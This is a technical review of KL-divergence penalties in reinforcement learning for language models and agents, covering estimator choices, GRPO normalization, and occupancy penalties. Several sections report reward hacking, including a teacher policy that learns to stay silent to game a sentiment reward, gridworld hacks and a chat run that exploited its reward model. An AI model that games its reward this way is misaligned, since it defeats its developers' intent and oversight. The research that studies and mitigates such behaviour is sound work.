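In this example, a response begins with A or B, which the reference uses equally often. After B, the reward is always 0.5. After A, the reward is 1 if the policy writes a particular later token and 0 otherwise. The reference writes that token 2% of the time after A. With β = 0.25, the best policy writes it 53% of the time after A, with a KL from the reference of 1.38 nats. The expected reward after A is 0.53, but only 0.18 after subtracting the KL penalty.

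With the full gradient, which includes this later KL, the policy begins with A only 22% of the time. With a penalty applied to each token separately, the first choice depends on expected rewards of 0.53 with A and 0.5 without it, and the policy begins with A 53% of the time. Its total KL is higher (0.73 nats instead of 0.47) and its net score is lower (0.33 instead of 0.39), although both policies have the same β and the same probabilities after A.

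DeepSeek's correction doesn't supply this term. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that, in general, reweighting samples corrects which policy an average refers to but doesn't add later costs to it. One way to include those costs is to treat the whole response as a single choice and apply k2 to its log-ratio. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) does this with estimated log-probabilities, for language models that don't write strictly from left to right. It avoids k3 because k3 includes an exponential of the log-ratio. If a response is 20 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, k3 is about 485 million and k2 is 200.

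Omitting the later-token part of the KL gradient matters little when every change is small. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient of the total KL exactly into a part for the current token and a part for later ones. The paper studies a frozen model whose behavior is altered by adding vectors to its internal activations. If those vectors have size $\epsilon$, the current-token part is generally proportional to $\epsilon$, while the later-token part is at most proportional to $\epsilon^2$. However, the bound adds up over all later positions, so it is weaker for long responses. It also doesn't show that the omission is harmless when a single token changes a lot.

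### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a single choice among 100 options, where they could compute the exact answer. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose over time, probably because the noise made the policy drift. With k3 in the loss, the policy approached the optimum for the reference-first KL instead of the optimum for the intended KL.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct per-token gradient reached similar rewards at each level of KL. The policy stayed close to the reference in these runs, so the two directions of KL were probably almost equal. The two methods differed when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model whose distribution was initially far from its own. k3 in the loss did little to reduce the KL. The correct per-token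 gradient reduced it, and including the later tokens reduced it faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both placements, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with β from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better final scores than k3 in the loss:

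| Model | Relative gain on mathematics | Relative gain on college science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These scores measure how capable the trained models are, not how well each setting preserves behavior. Lower β generally gave higher scores, and in a separate test on code reasoning, training with no KL penalty did best. Shah and colleagues also measured the reference-first KL during training on mathematics and biology questions. It was lower with k3 in the loss on both, so by that measure the setting with the worse scores kept the model closer to where it started.

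In runs where the samples came from a policy 5 to 20 updates behind the one being trained, both stable combinations prevented failures that occurred without a KL penalty.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* seems to contradict the result for k1 in the reward, because training with that setting collapsed on all three Qwen3 models the paper tested. The likely reason is GRPO's normalization, which subtracts a group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group passes, their rewards differ only in the KL term, and GRPO scales those differences up to a standard deviation of 1, whatever the value of β. Shah and colleagues used a baseline that subtracts an average but doesn't divide.

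The paper's alternative, FRPO, normalizes the rewards first and then, at each token, subtracts β times the sum of the current and later log-ratios. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with FRPO solved 63.9% of the 2024 AIME competition problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% with a KL penalty in the loss and 53.1% with no penalty. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty in the loss did better, with 46.5% against FRPO's 41.1%. The theory for including later tokens is solid, but the evidence that doing so improves training is mixed.

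### Averaging over response length

GRPO normally averages over the tokens in each response. Whether this weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward in long responses depends on whether the reward term is averaged too. In the objective that *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives, both terms are inside the average. For a response of $L$ tokens, both are divided by $L$, so the penalty per nat relative to that response's reward is still β.

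What changes is how strongly different responses pull on the network's shared weights. A nat of KL in a 50-token refusal pulls 20 times as hard as a nat in a 1,000-token solution. If the pressure to change comes from rewards on long solutions, short refusals in the same batch therefore have an effective β 20 times as high as the solutions do. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch, as Shah and colleagues did, gives every nat the same weight. *DeepTool* (2026) divides by the number of tokens in the group of responses to one prompt, which removes differences within the group but not between prompts. (The paper's formula includes a k3 penalty, but its settings put β at 0.0, so the penalty had no effect.)

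If code averages the KL over tokens but doesn't divide the reward by length, the effective β falls as answers get longer. At a nominal β of 0.1, each nat of KL adds 0.01 to the penalty in a 10-token answer and 0.0001 in a 1,000-token one. The policy can also lower its penalty by padding. Adding 900 tokens with no KL to a 100-token answer with 5 nats of KL cuts the average from 0.05 to 0.005 nats per token.

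Published formulas can be ambiguous about whether the KL term is inside the token average. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes the KL after the average in its GRPO objective, so it looks like a separate penalty on the whole response, but in the gradient the KL is inside the average.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the effective β, by an amount that depends on the prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that for pass-or-fail rewards with a pass rate of $p$, the division multiplies the reward gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and leaves a separate KL penalty unchanged. The effective β is half its nominal value at a pass rate of 50% and a tenth of it at 1%, so the penalty is weakest relative to the reward on prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always passes. The version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* avoids this effect because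 it subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Does the penalty fall mainly on long content?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* that a per-token KL penalty keeps a model's attempts at a problem close to the reference policy but leaves the model nearly free to learn when to revise them. They divide a response into long attempts and short decisions about whether to stop or try again. If each token departs from the reference by 0.01 nats, a 300-token attempt adds 3 nats to the penalty and a one-token decision adds 0.01.

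The conclusion assumes that every token departs from the reference by a similar amount. An attempt adds no KL, however long it is, if the policy gives its tokens the same probabilities as the reference does. Raising the probability of a decision to revise from 10% to 100% adds 2.3 nats. Making the policy always use a line of reasoning that the reference uses 10% of the time also adds 2.3 nats, provided the policy keeps the reference's relative odds among ways of writing it. This is true whether the reasoning is 30 tokens long or 3,000. Much of the change may occur at the few tokens that determine which approach is used.

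When training slightly shifts the policy's distribution at every token, long passages accumulate more KL than single decisions, as the argument implies. Shared weights can cause such a shift, as can a reward model that scores one style slightly higher.

It also matters where the penalty is applied. Zhao and colleagues analyze a penalty in the reward, where the penalty on a decision to try again also includes the KL of the attempt that follows. That KL would be about 3 nats in their setup, so the penalty would discourage revising. The argument works better for a penalty in the loss, where the decision's penalty depends only on its own KL, 0.01 nats.

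The experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. On multiplying a three-digit number by a six-digit one, the reinforcement-learned model got 90% right and the supervised model got 49%. On harder problems, the reinforcement-learned model still rejected roughly half of its wrong answers, while the supervised model's rejection rate fell toward zero. This is good evidence that the reinforcement-learned model learned to make better decisions about revising. Because the experiments don't vary the KL penalty, they don't show whether a light penalty on those decisions was the cause.

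### Does the penalty favor changing only the answer?

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study training without correct answers. The model answers each problem several times, and a majority-vote reward goes to responses that match the most common answer. Models often improved at first and then collapsed, eventually giving the same final answer to different problems. Ye, Zhang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty favors this collapse, because changing the reasoning adds KL at many tokens, while changing only the answer adds it at a few.

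Counting tokens again gives the wrong comparison. Consider a problem where the reference follows one line of reasoning 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The first normally leads to the answer 12 and the second to 7, and the reference contradicts its own reasoning only once in a thousand responses. There are two ways to make the policy answer 7 nearly always:

| What changes | Total KL |
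|---|---|
| Always use the second line of reasoning | 2.3 nats |
| Keep the reasoning and always write 7 | 6.2 nats |

Changing only the answer takes more KL because, by the end of the reasoning, the reference puts almost all its probability on one answer. The penalty on total KL therefore favors changing the reasoning, the opposite of the paper's claim. The claim holds when the reasoning doesn't determine the answer. If the reference assigns 7 a probability of 0.1 after either line of reasoning, changing the answer to 7 takes 2.3 nats, and changing the reasoning doesn't reduce that.

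With the penalty in the loss, training gives early tokens no credit for choosing the second line of reasoning, even though that choice would avoid a large KL at the answer. Ye and colleagues also used β = 0.005, so the penalty was 0.03 for 6.2 nats and 0.01 for 2.3 nats, while the reward for matching the majority was 1. A penalty that small could hardly steer the policy either way.

The paper's analysis of the reward gradient explains the collapse better. The reward directly reinforces the tokens of the majority answer, and the same output weights serve every problem, so making an answer more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others. That answer then wins more votes, and the reward reinforces it again. Ye and colleagues tested this by reducing how much of the reward gradient reached the answer tokens. Training was stable when none or a quarter of the gradient reached them,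 gradually got worse with half, and collapsed quickly with three quarters. β was the same in all these runs, so the results suggest that the reward gradient caused the collapse.

Under majority voting, the measured KL rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. With longer training, accuracy fell almost to zero while the overall KL stayed low.

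## Controlled experiments: a small budget spent on a lasting change

A policy can change its behavior for a whole episode with only a few nats of KL if its first changes make the later ones likely under the reference. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this can happen when the reference is trained to imitate people, and they give an example in a language model.

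### Why an imitator leaves room for simple behavior

Suppose we trust the people who produced the training data to avoid some bad outcome. The reference policy is only a model that predicts those people. Training makes KL(people‖reference) small, so the reference has to give reasonable probability to whatever people do. It can also give a little probability to things they would never do, because this hardly raises the KL. Doing such things 1% of the time adds only about 0.01 nats. The penalty in reinforcement learning then keeps KL(policy‖reference) small, but the two constraints together don't limit KL(policy‖people). If the policy copies this reference exactly, KL(policy‖reference) is zero and KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

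The theorem concerns an idealized imitator called *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every predictor that a computer program could implement. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs start with much more weight than long ones. The imitator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrives.

Let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time. For each program in the mixture there is a modified program that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and afterwards predicts the actions of some reward-seeking policy $\pi^*$. The modification adds at most $\Delta$ bits to the program, where

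$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, $U$ is the utility function being maximized, $\xi$ is the imitator and $h$ is the history so far. We want $\pi^*$ to exceed utility $v$, which can be any value below the best achievable. The modified program searches for such a policy and needs the product $v\,\xi(h)$ to determine when to stop. The constant $d$ accounts for the length of the search code.

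Each modified program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Until $E$ happens the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights. When $E$ arrives, the modified programs together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of future actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it, and

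$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi) \le \Delta \ln 2$$

for the whole rest of the episode. (The published theorem states a slightly looser version.)

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the episode or the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can match the reference until such an event occurs, using no KL, and then switch.

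How worrying this is depends on the size of $\Delta$, which nobody knows for a realistic case. If the switch took 100 bits, the bound would be 69 nats, far more than the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used. The result matters more for long-running agents, because 69 nats spread over a million tokens is less than a ten-thousandth of a nat per token. The theorem also assumes an imitator that no computer can run exactly, which Cohen and colleagues describe as the main limitation of their negative result. They argue that if even an ideally careful and open-minded predictor has this problem, we should expect it in systems that come closer to that ideal.

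They don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure. A total-variation limit of 0.05 would let a policy take actions 5% of the time that the reference never takes, whereas any finite KL limit rules out such actions. They also prove that under a total-variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward become more likely, even when the reference perfectly imitates the trusted people.

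### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, continue a transcript of a conversation between a teacher and a student, without any chat training. The trained policy wrote the teacher's lines. The unmodified model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more positive text. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

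The first experiments used the usual fixed penalty per token, and none of the coefficients tried worked. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty no longer held it back, and a penalty large enough to hold it back kept it from learning anything. The exact theory also has such a threshold.

They then built a hard KL limit into the network. At each token, the policy sets the fraction of its remaining KL budget to use, and a custom layer mixes its proposed distribution with the reference's until the KL at that token matches that amount. The log-ratio of the sampled token is then subtracted from the budget. They raised the total budget gradually over the first half of training, to either 10 or 20 nats per episode.

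With 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student also replied with nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5). Rewards add up over the episode, so many empty exchanges can earn more than a few cheerful ones. For example, if an ordinary exchange took 50 tokens and five fit in an episode, the total reward would be at most 5. If an empty exchange took 10 tokens, 25 would fit, for a total of 12.5. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for more replies. Ten nats were too few to cover the change in spacing, and the 10-nat policy wasn't always silent, but it used almost all its budget to become silent more often.

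Most of the KL came in the first few replies. The chain rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference gives an empty first reply a probability of 1%, an empty second reply 10% if the first was empty, an empty third 50% if the first two were, and each later one 95%. A policy that always stays silent then has a KL of 4.6, 2.3 and 0.7 nats on the first three replies and 0.05 nats on each one after that. Twenty more silent replies add only one nat, for a total of 8.6. The reference's rising probabilities are reasonable, because a conversation with several empty replies will probably contain more.

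Cohen and colleagues argue that the policy is much further from human behavior than from the reference. A policy that always did something the reference does with probability one in 22,000 would have a KL of 10 nats from the reference. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so they guess that the policy's KL from the real data is above 10 nats. They didn't measure this, but it is plausible, because text collected from the web includes blank forms and broken transcripts, and a base model imitates those along with real teachers.

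GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts from different policies. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first-named policy won, with 95% margins of error of two to five points.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

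Cohen and colleagues then continued training with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. The teacher's empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20 nats because more of the transcript came after the switch. They were also more frequent with 20 nats over 512 tokens than with 10 nats over 256 tokens, although both budgets average 0.039 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL rather than KL per token. The bound on how common any single behavior can become supports this advice, since it depends only on total KL.

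The experiment supports part of the theorem's argument by showing that a predictive model assigns enough probability to a simple pattern for reinforcement learning to converge on it. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple. Silence is probably the best strategy for this reward, but as Cohen and colleagues point out, being optimal isn't what makes it simple.

The evidence comes from one task, one model from late 2023 and seven training runs, three with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10. The results exclude one 10-nat run because its agent earned much less reward than the others, so they describe agents that found the strategy and don't show how reliably training finds it. There seems to be no published replication with a newer model.

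### A reference that declines to guess

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over all the models of human behavior that might be true. The cautious one keeps only the models that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a\mid h).$$

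The set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ contains each model whose current weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it by weight.

Suppose two equally weighted models remain, and they give three possible actions these probabilities:

| Action | First model | Second model | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.29 |
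| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |

With the average as the reference, always choosing C results in a KL divergence of 5.3 nats. With the minimum as the reference, the divergence is infinite, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to people choosing C. The minimum probabilities add up to 0.89, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.11.

If α is small enough, the true model of the people stays in the set forever with high probability. As long as it does, the cautious reference never gives an action more probability than the people do, so the policy's KL from the people can't exceed its KL from the reference. Keeping the policy within ten nats of the reference therefore also keeps it within ten nats of the people, which isn't guaranteed when the reference is an ordinary imitator.

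Earlier work by Cohen and others proved that the requests for help become rare, in the sense that the sum of their cubed probabilities over infinite time is finite. But nobody can compute this reference for a real model. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step toward it, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every plausible model. They also accept that staying close to human behavior may limit what a very capable system can achieve.

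The proposal conflicts with the fix that Rudner and colleagues found for simulated robots. Their Gaussian process spreads probability widely in unfamiliar states so that the policy can explore. According to the theorem, a reward-seeking policy can exploit that spread. Whether a developer should want this spread depends on whether the greater danger is that the policy copies a bad guess by the reference or that it finds a new way to score well.

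In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) continue the theoretical work without a KL penalty. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that some actions lead to a very large loss. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids new schemes that might lead to that loss, and a trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a threshold. They prove that the optimizing policy never triggers a simple, checkable condition before a mentor has. This addresses the switch in the earlier theorem, which relied on simple events with no precedent. Like the cautious reference, this design is theoretical.

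### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Silent teachers are one case of a more general effect, in which a policy's early actions change the situations it meets later. The *occupancy measure* describes how often a policy is in each state and takes each action there:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The *discount factor* γ gives less weight to later steps. At γ = 0.99, roughly the next hundred steps matter. A policy's average reward is the reward averaged over its occupancy measure.

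*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a four-state problem to show that a slight change in actions can greatly change occupancy. The agent almost always starts in one state and can move to a second that it can never leave. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy moves with probability 1% at each step and spends half its discounted time in each of these states. A policy that moves with probability 2% has a KL of only 0.004 nats from the reference at the first state, but spends two thirds of its discounted time in the second. If the measured reward is 1 in the second state and −1 in the first, and the true reward is the reverse, the measured reward from these two states rises from 0 to 0.33 while the true reward falls from 0 to −0.33. The other two states, which the policy can't affect, keep the measured and true rewards correlated under the reference.

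Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their proof fixes the penalty first, then chooses γ so close to 1 that the change incurs almost no penalty per step. As γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999 in the example, the average KL falls from 0.0013 to 0.00013 nats per step, but the discounted sum stays at 0.13 nats. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against judging safety by average KL per step, but a weaker one against penalizing the total.

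### Penalizing occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues call a measured reward a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. Hacking under this definition requires the policy to move away from the reference's occupancy measure, because the correlation is only known to hold there.

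They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac1r\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

Both gains are relative to the reference, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}} - 1$ under the trained policy. It uses the ratio itself where KL uses the log of the ratio, so it penalizes new behavior far more heavily. Raising a behavior's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

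The guarantee is hard to obtain. If $r$ is 0.5 and the policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the bound is positive only when $\chi^2$ is below 1.33. That rules out any policy that visits only situations making up less than 43% of what the reference policy encounters. In some problems, no policy makes the bound positive, even though some policies are better than the reference.

Occupancy measures are too complicated to calculate in most environments. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a discriminator network to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the reference's. A perfectly trained discriminator gives the log of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and their algorithm, ORPO, turns that log ratio into a penalty on the reward.

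They tested it in five environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the policy controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. Without a penalty, a car learns to stop on the ramp so that highway traffic can keep moving.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the policy gives insulin. The proxy favors saving money on insulin and the true reward measures health.
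- In a chat task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and one square makes every tomato look watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
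|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | | 7.07 |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | | 6.86 |
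| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse seen without one, at least in the median run, but the penalties differed in how much improvement they allowed. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, action penalties left the policy about where it started, while occupancy penalties let it improve. For glucose, the best occupancy penalty did nearly as well as training on the true reward. A small reduction in each insulin dose barely changes the action distribution but moves a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, so an action penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevents useful changes. In the traffic task, the gap between action and occupancy penalties was small, and penalties on state occupancy alone did no better than action penalties.

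These results show each method at its best, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the coefficients using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The choice matters a lot. In the pandemic task, halving the best coefficient for the state-action chi-squared penalty lowered the median from −11.17 to −27.16, far below the reference.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, retested ORPO and found that its policies still visited some states and actions that the reference never did, even though the penalty there should in theory be enormous. The original code gave the discriminator only a few updates per round, so its estimates were poor. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. Their own method optimizes for the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, and it did better than ORPO in such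 worst cases. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator flagged no states that the reference never visited, and Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether there were none or the discriminator had missed them.

### What this means for text

The chat column has no occupancy results because the two penalties are the same for a chat model. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each piece of text, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL then equals the discounted sum of the per-token KLs.

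They expect the two KLs to differ once language models use tools or hold long conversations, but whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, each state still has a single history, and the probabilities of user and tool messages cancel in the ratio, so the two KLs remain equal. They differ only if the occupancy measure is over something coarser that many transcripts can lead to, such as the files on a computer or the balance of an account.

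A reader of Cohen and colleagues' LessWrong post similarly suggested penalizing odd high-level summaries of a text as well as odd tokens. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between summaries can't exceed the KL between the full texts, and the same holds for any coarser occupancy measure. Limiting the KL between texts to ten nats therefore also limits the KL between their summaries to ten nats. A coarser penalty could still be useful because it ignores harmless changes in wording, so a developer could make it much stronger without blocking those changes.

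The chat task did compare KL with chi-squared. The medians were close, at 16.81 and 16.94, but chi-squared was more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the reference, the chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of the time. The KL runs won 12% to 54% of the time, because one of the five hacked the reward.

This may be due more to the code than to KL. For KL, Laidlaw and colleagues added the k3 formula to the loss, and k3 barely resists making a rare behavior common. Their chi-squared formula does resist it, through a term that grows with the ratio of new to old probability. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with a correct KL gradient.

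### When no penalty weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether an occupancy penalty could select the right behavior in four gridworlds. They trained three policies in each one. The frozen policy, used as the reference, learned in a safe version of the world with no opportunity to hack. The hacking policy learned from the flawed reward, and the wanted policy learned from the true reward. They scored each policy by its flawed reward minus a penalty weight λ times its occupancy divergence from the frozen policy, and checked whether any λ would give the wanted policy a higher score than both of the others.

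Suppose the frozen policy has a reward of 0, the wanted policy has a reward of 4 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy has a reward of 10 at a divergence of 3. The wanted policy beats the frozen one only if λ is below 2, and it beats the hacking one only if λ is above 6. No single weight can do both. If the hacking policy were at a divergence of 8, any λ between 1 and 2 would work. In general, when the hack is further from the reference than the wanted policy is, a suitable weight exists only if

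$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}} - J_{\text{wanted}}}{D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{wanted}}} < \frac{J_{\text{wanted}} - J_{\text{frozen}}}{D_{\text{wanted}}},$$

where $J$ is the flawed reward and $D$ is the divergence. Nothing in this condition is specific to occupancy, so it applies equally to a penalty on total KL.

The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which a suitable weight existed. Opryshko and colleagues added randomness to the policies in two ways, with a softmax over estimated action values and with a 5% chance of a random action.

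| Randomness and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No penalty weight worked in the rocks-and-diamonds world, where a switch changes the measured reward for a rock from −1 to 10 while a diamond stays at 1. When a hack's reward is this high, a penalty can rule it out without also ruling out the wanted policy only if the hack is very far from the reference policy.

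The test ranks existing policies and doesn't train any with the penalty. Training might find a fourth policy that is better than the frozen one and doesn't hack, or it might fail to find the wanted policy even where a suitable weight exists. One of the conditions on λ in the paper's appendix has its inequality reversed. This is probably a typo, but if the code had the same mistake, the percentages would be wrong. Opryshko and colleagues ran the test to support their own method, which screens each new experience before the agent learns from it and needs a starting set of experience free of hacking.

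This kind of test is possible in a gridworld because researchers know the true reward, can train a policy on it, and can estimate the occupancy measure from a thousand runs. Because that estimate comes directly from runs, the failures in the table can't come from a poorly trained discriminator, as some of ORPO's did. None of this is available for a language model asked to be honest or helpful. And four small worlds designed to contain a tempting hack can't show how often the hack in a real training run is closer to the reference, or earns more reward, than the behavior developers want.

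The choice of reference policy probably explains much of the disagreement with Laidlaw and colleagues, whose occupancy penalties did very well on a similar tomato-watering task. Their reference was trained on the true reward and took a random action 10% of the time, so it was already close to the wanted behavior. Opryshko and colleagues' reference came from a different version of the world, and the wanted policy was often far from it.

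## Measurements of trained models: which tokens change

Unlike in a gridworld, researchers don't know the true reward for a language model, but they can see exactly what training changed by comparing the original and trained models' next-token probabilities on the same text. Training on mathematics changed these probabilities substantially at few positions, mostly those where the original model was uncertain. The exact theory predicts roughly this pattern for a KL penalty, but the pattern also appeared in models trained without one.

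### Few positions change

The most detailed measurements come from *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba. It compares the open base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit on a token's probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO under stricter constraints.

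Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in the AIME mathematics competition. At each token, Meng and colleagues gave both models the text so far and computed the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between their next-token distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(\pi_{\text{ref}} + \pi).$$

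This divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. The team found similar patterns on graduate-level science questions and in a Mistral model.

The main measurements kept only each model's most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.7, because the models had sampled their responses that way. This truncation can hide changes. If a token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.75, it is the only token left in both truncated distributions, so the measured divergence is zero even though the KL is at least 0.22 nats. A check with estimated full distributions still found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions. However, very small changes can add up over a long response. The measurements therefore show how many positions changed a lot, but not what share of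 the total KL those positions account for.

Average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little near the end. Meng and colleagues link the early changes to the choice of approach, and the late ones to how the answer is formatted and when the response ends. Individual responses varied widely, with large changes scattered throughout. When the team tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during training, the largest divergences grew fastest.

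Even where the divergence was above 0.1, the trained model's top choice was usually a token that already had high probability under the base model. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top choices at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and SimpleRL had almost none. But a DAPO response can contain around 300 such positions, so 5% would be about 15 tokens per response.

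### Swapping tokens between models

A large change in probabilities may not affect the answer, so Meng and colleagues tested whether these changes did by combining two models to generate each response. The base model generated the text, except that the trained model supplied the next token whenever the divergence between the two exceeded a threshold. A second experiment reversed the roles. The table shows how many substituted tokens it took to recover the gain from training in the first experiment and to remove it in the second.

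| Trained model and test | Trained model's tokens inserted | Base model's accuracy | Base model's tokens inserted | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → above 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → above 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → below 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → above 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → below 4% |
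| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → above 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → below 4.5% |

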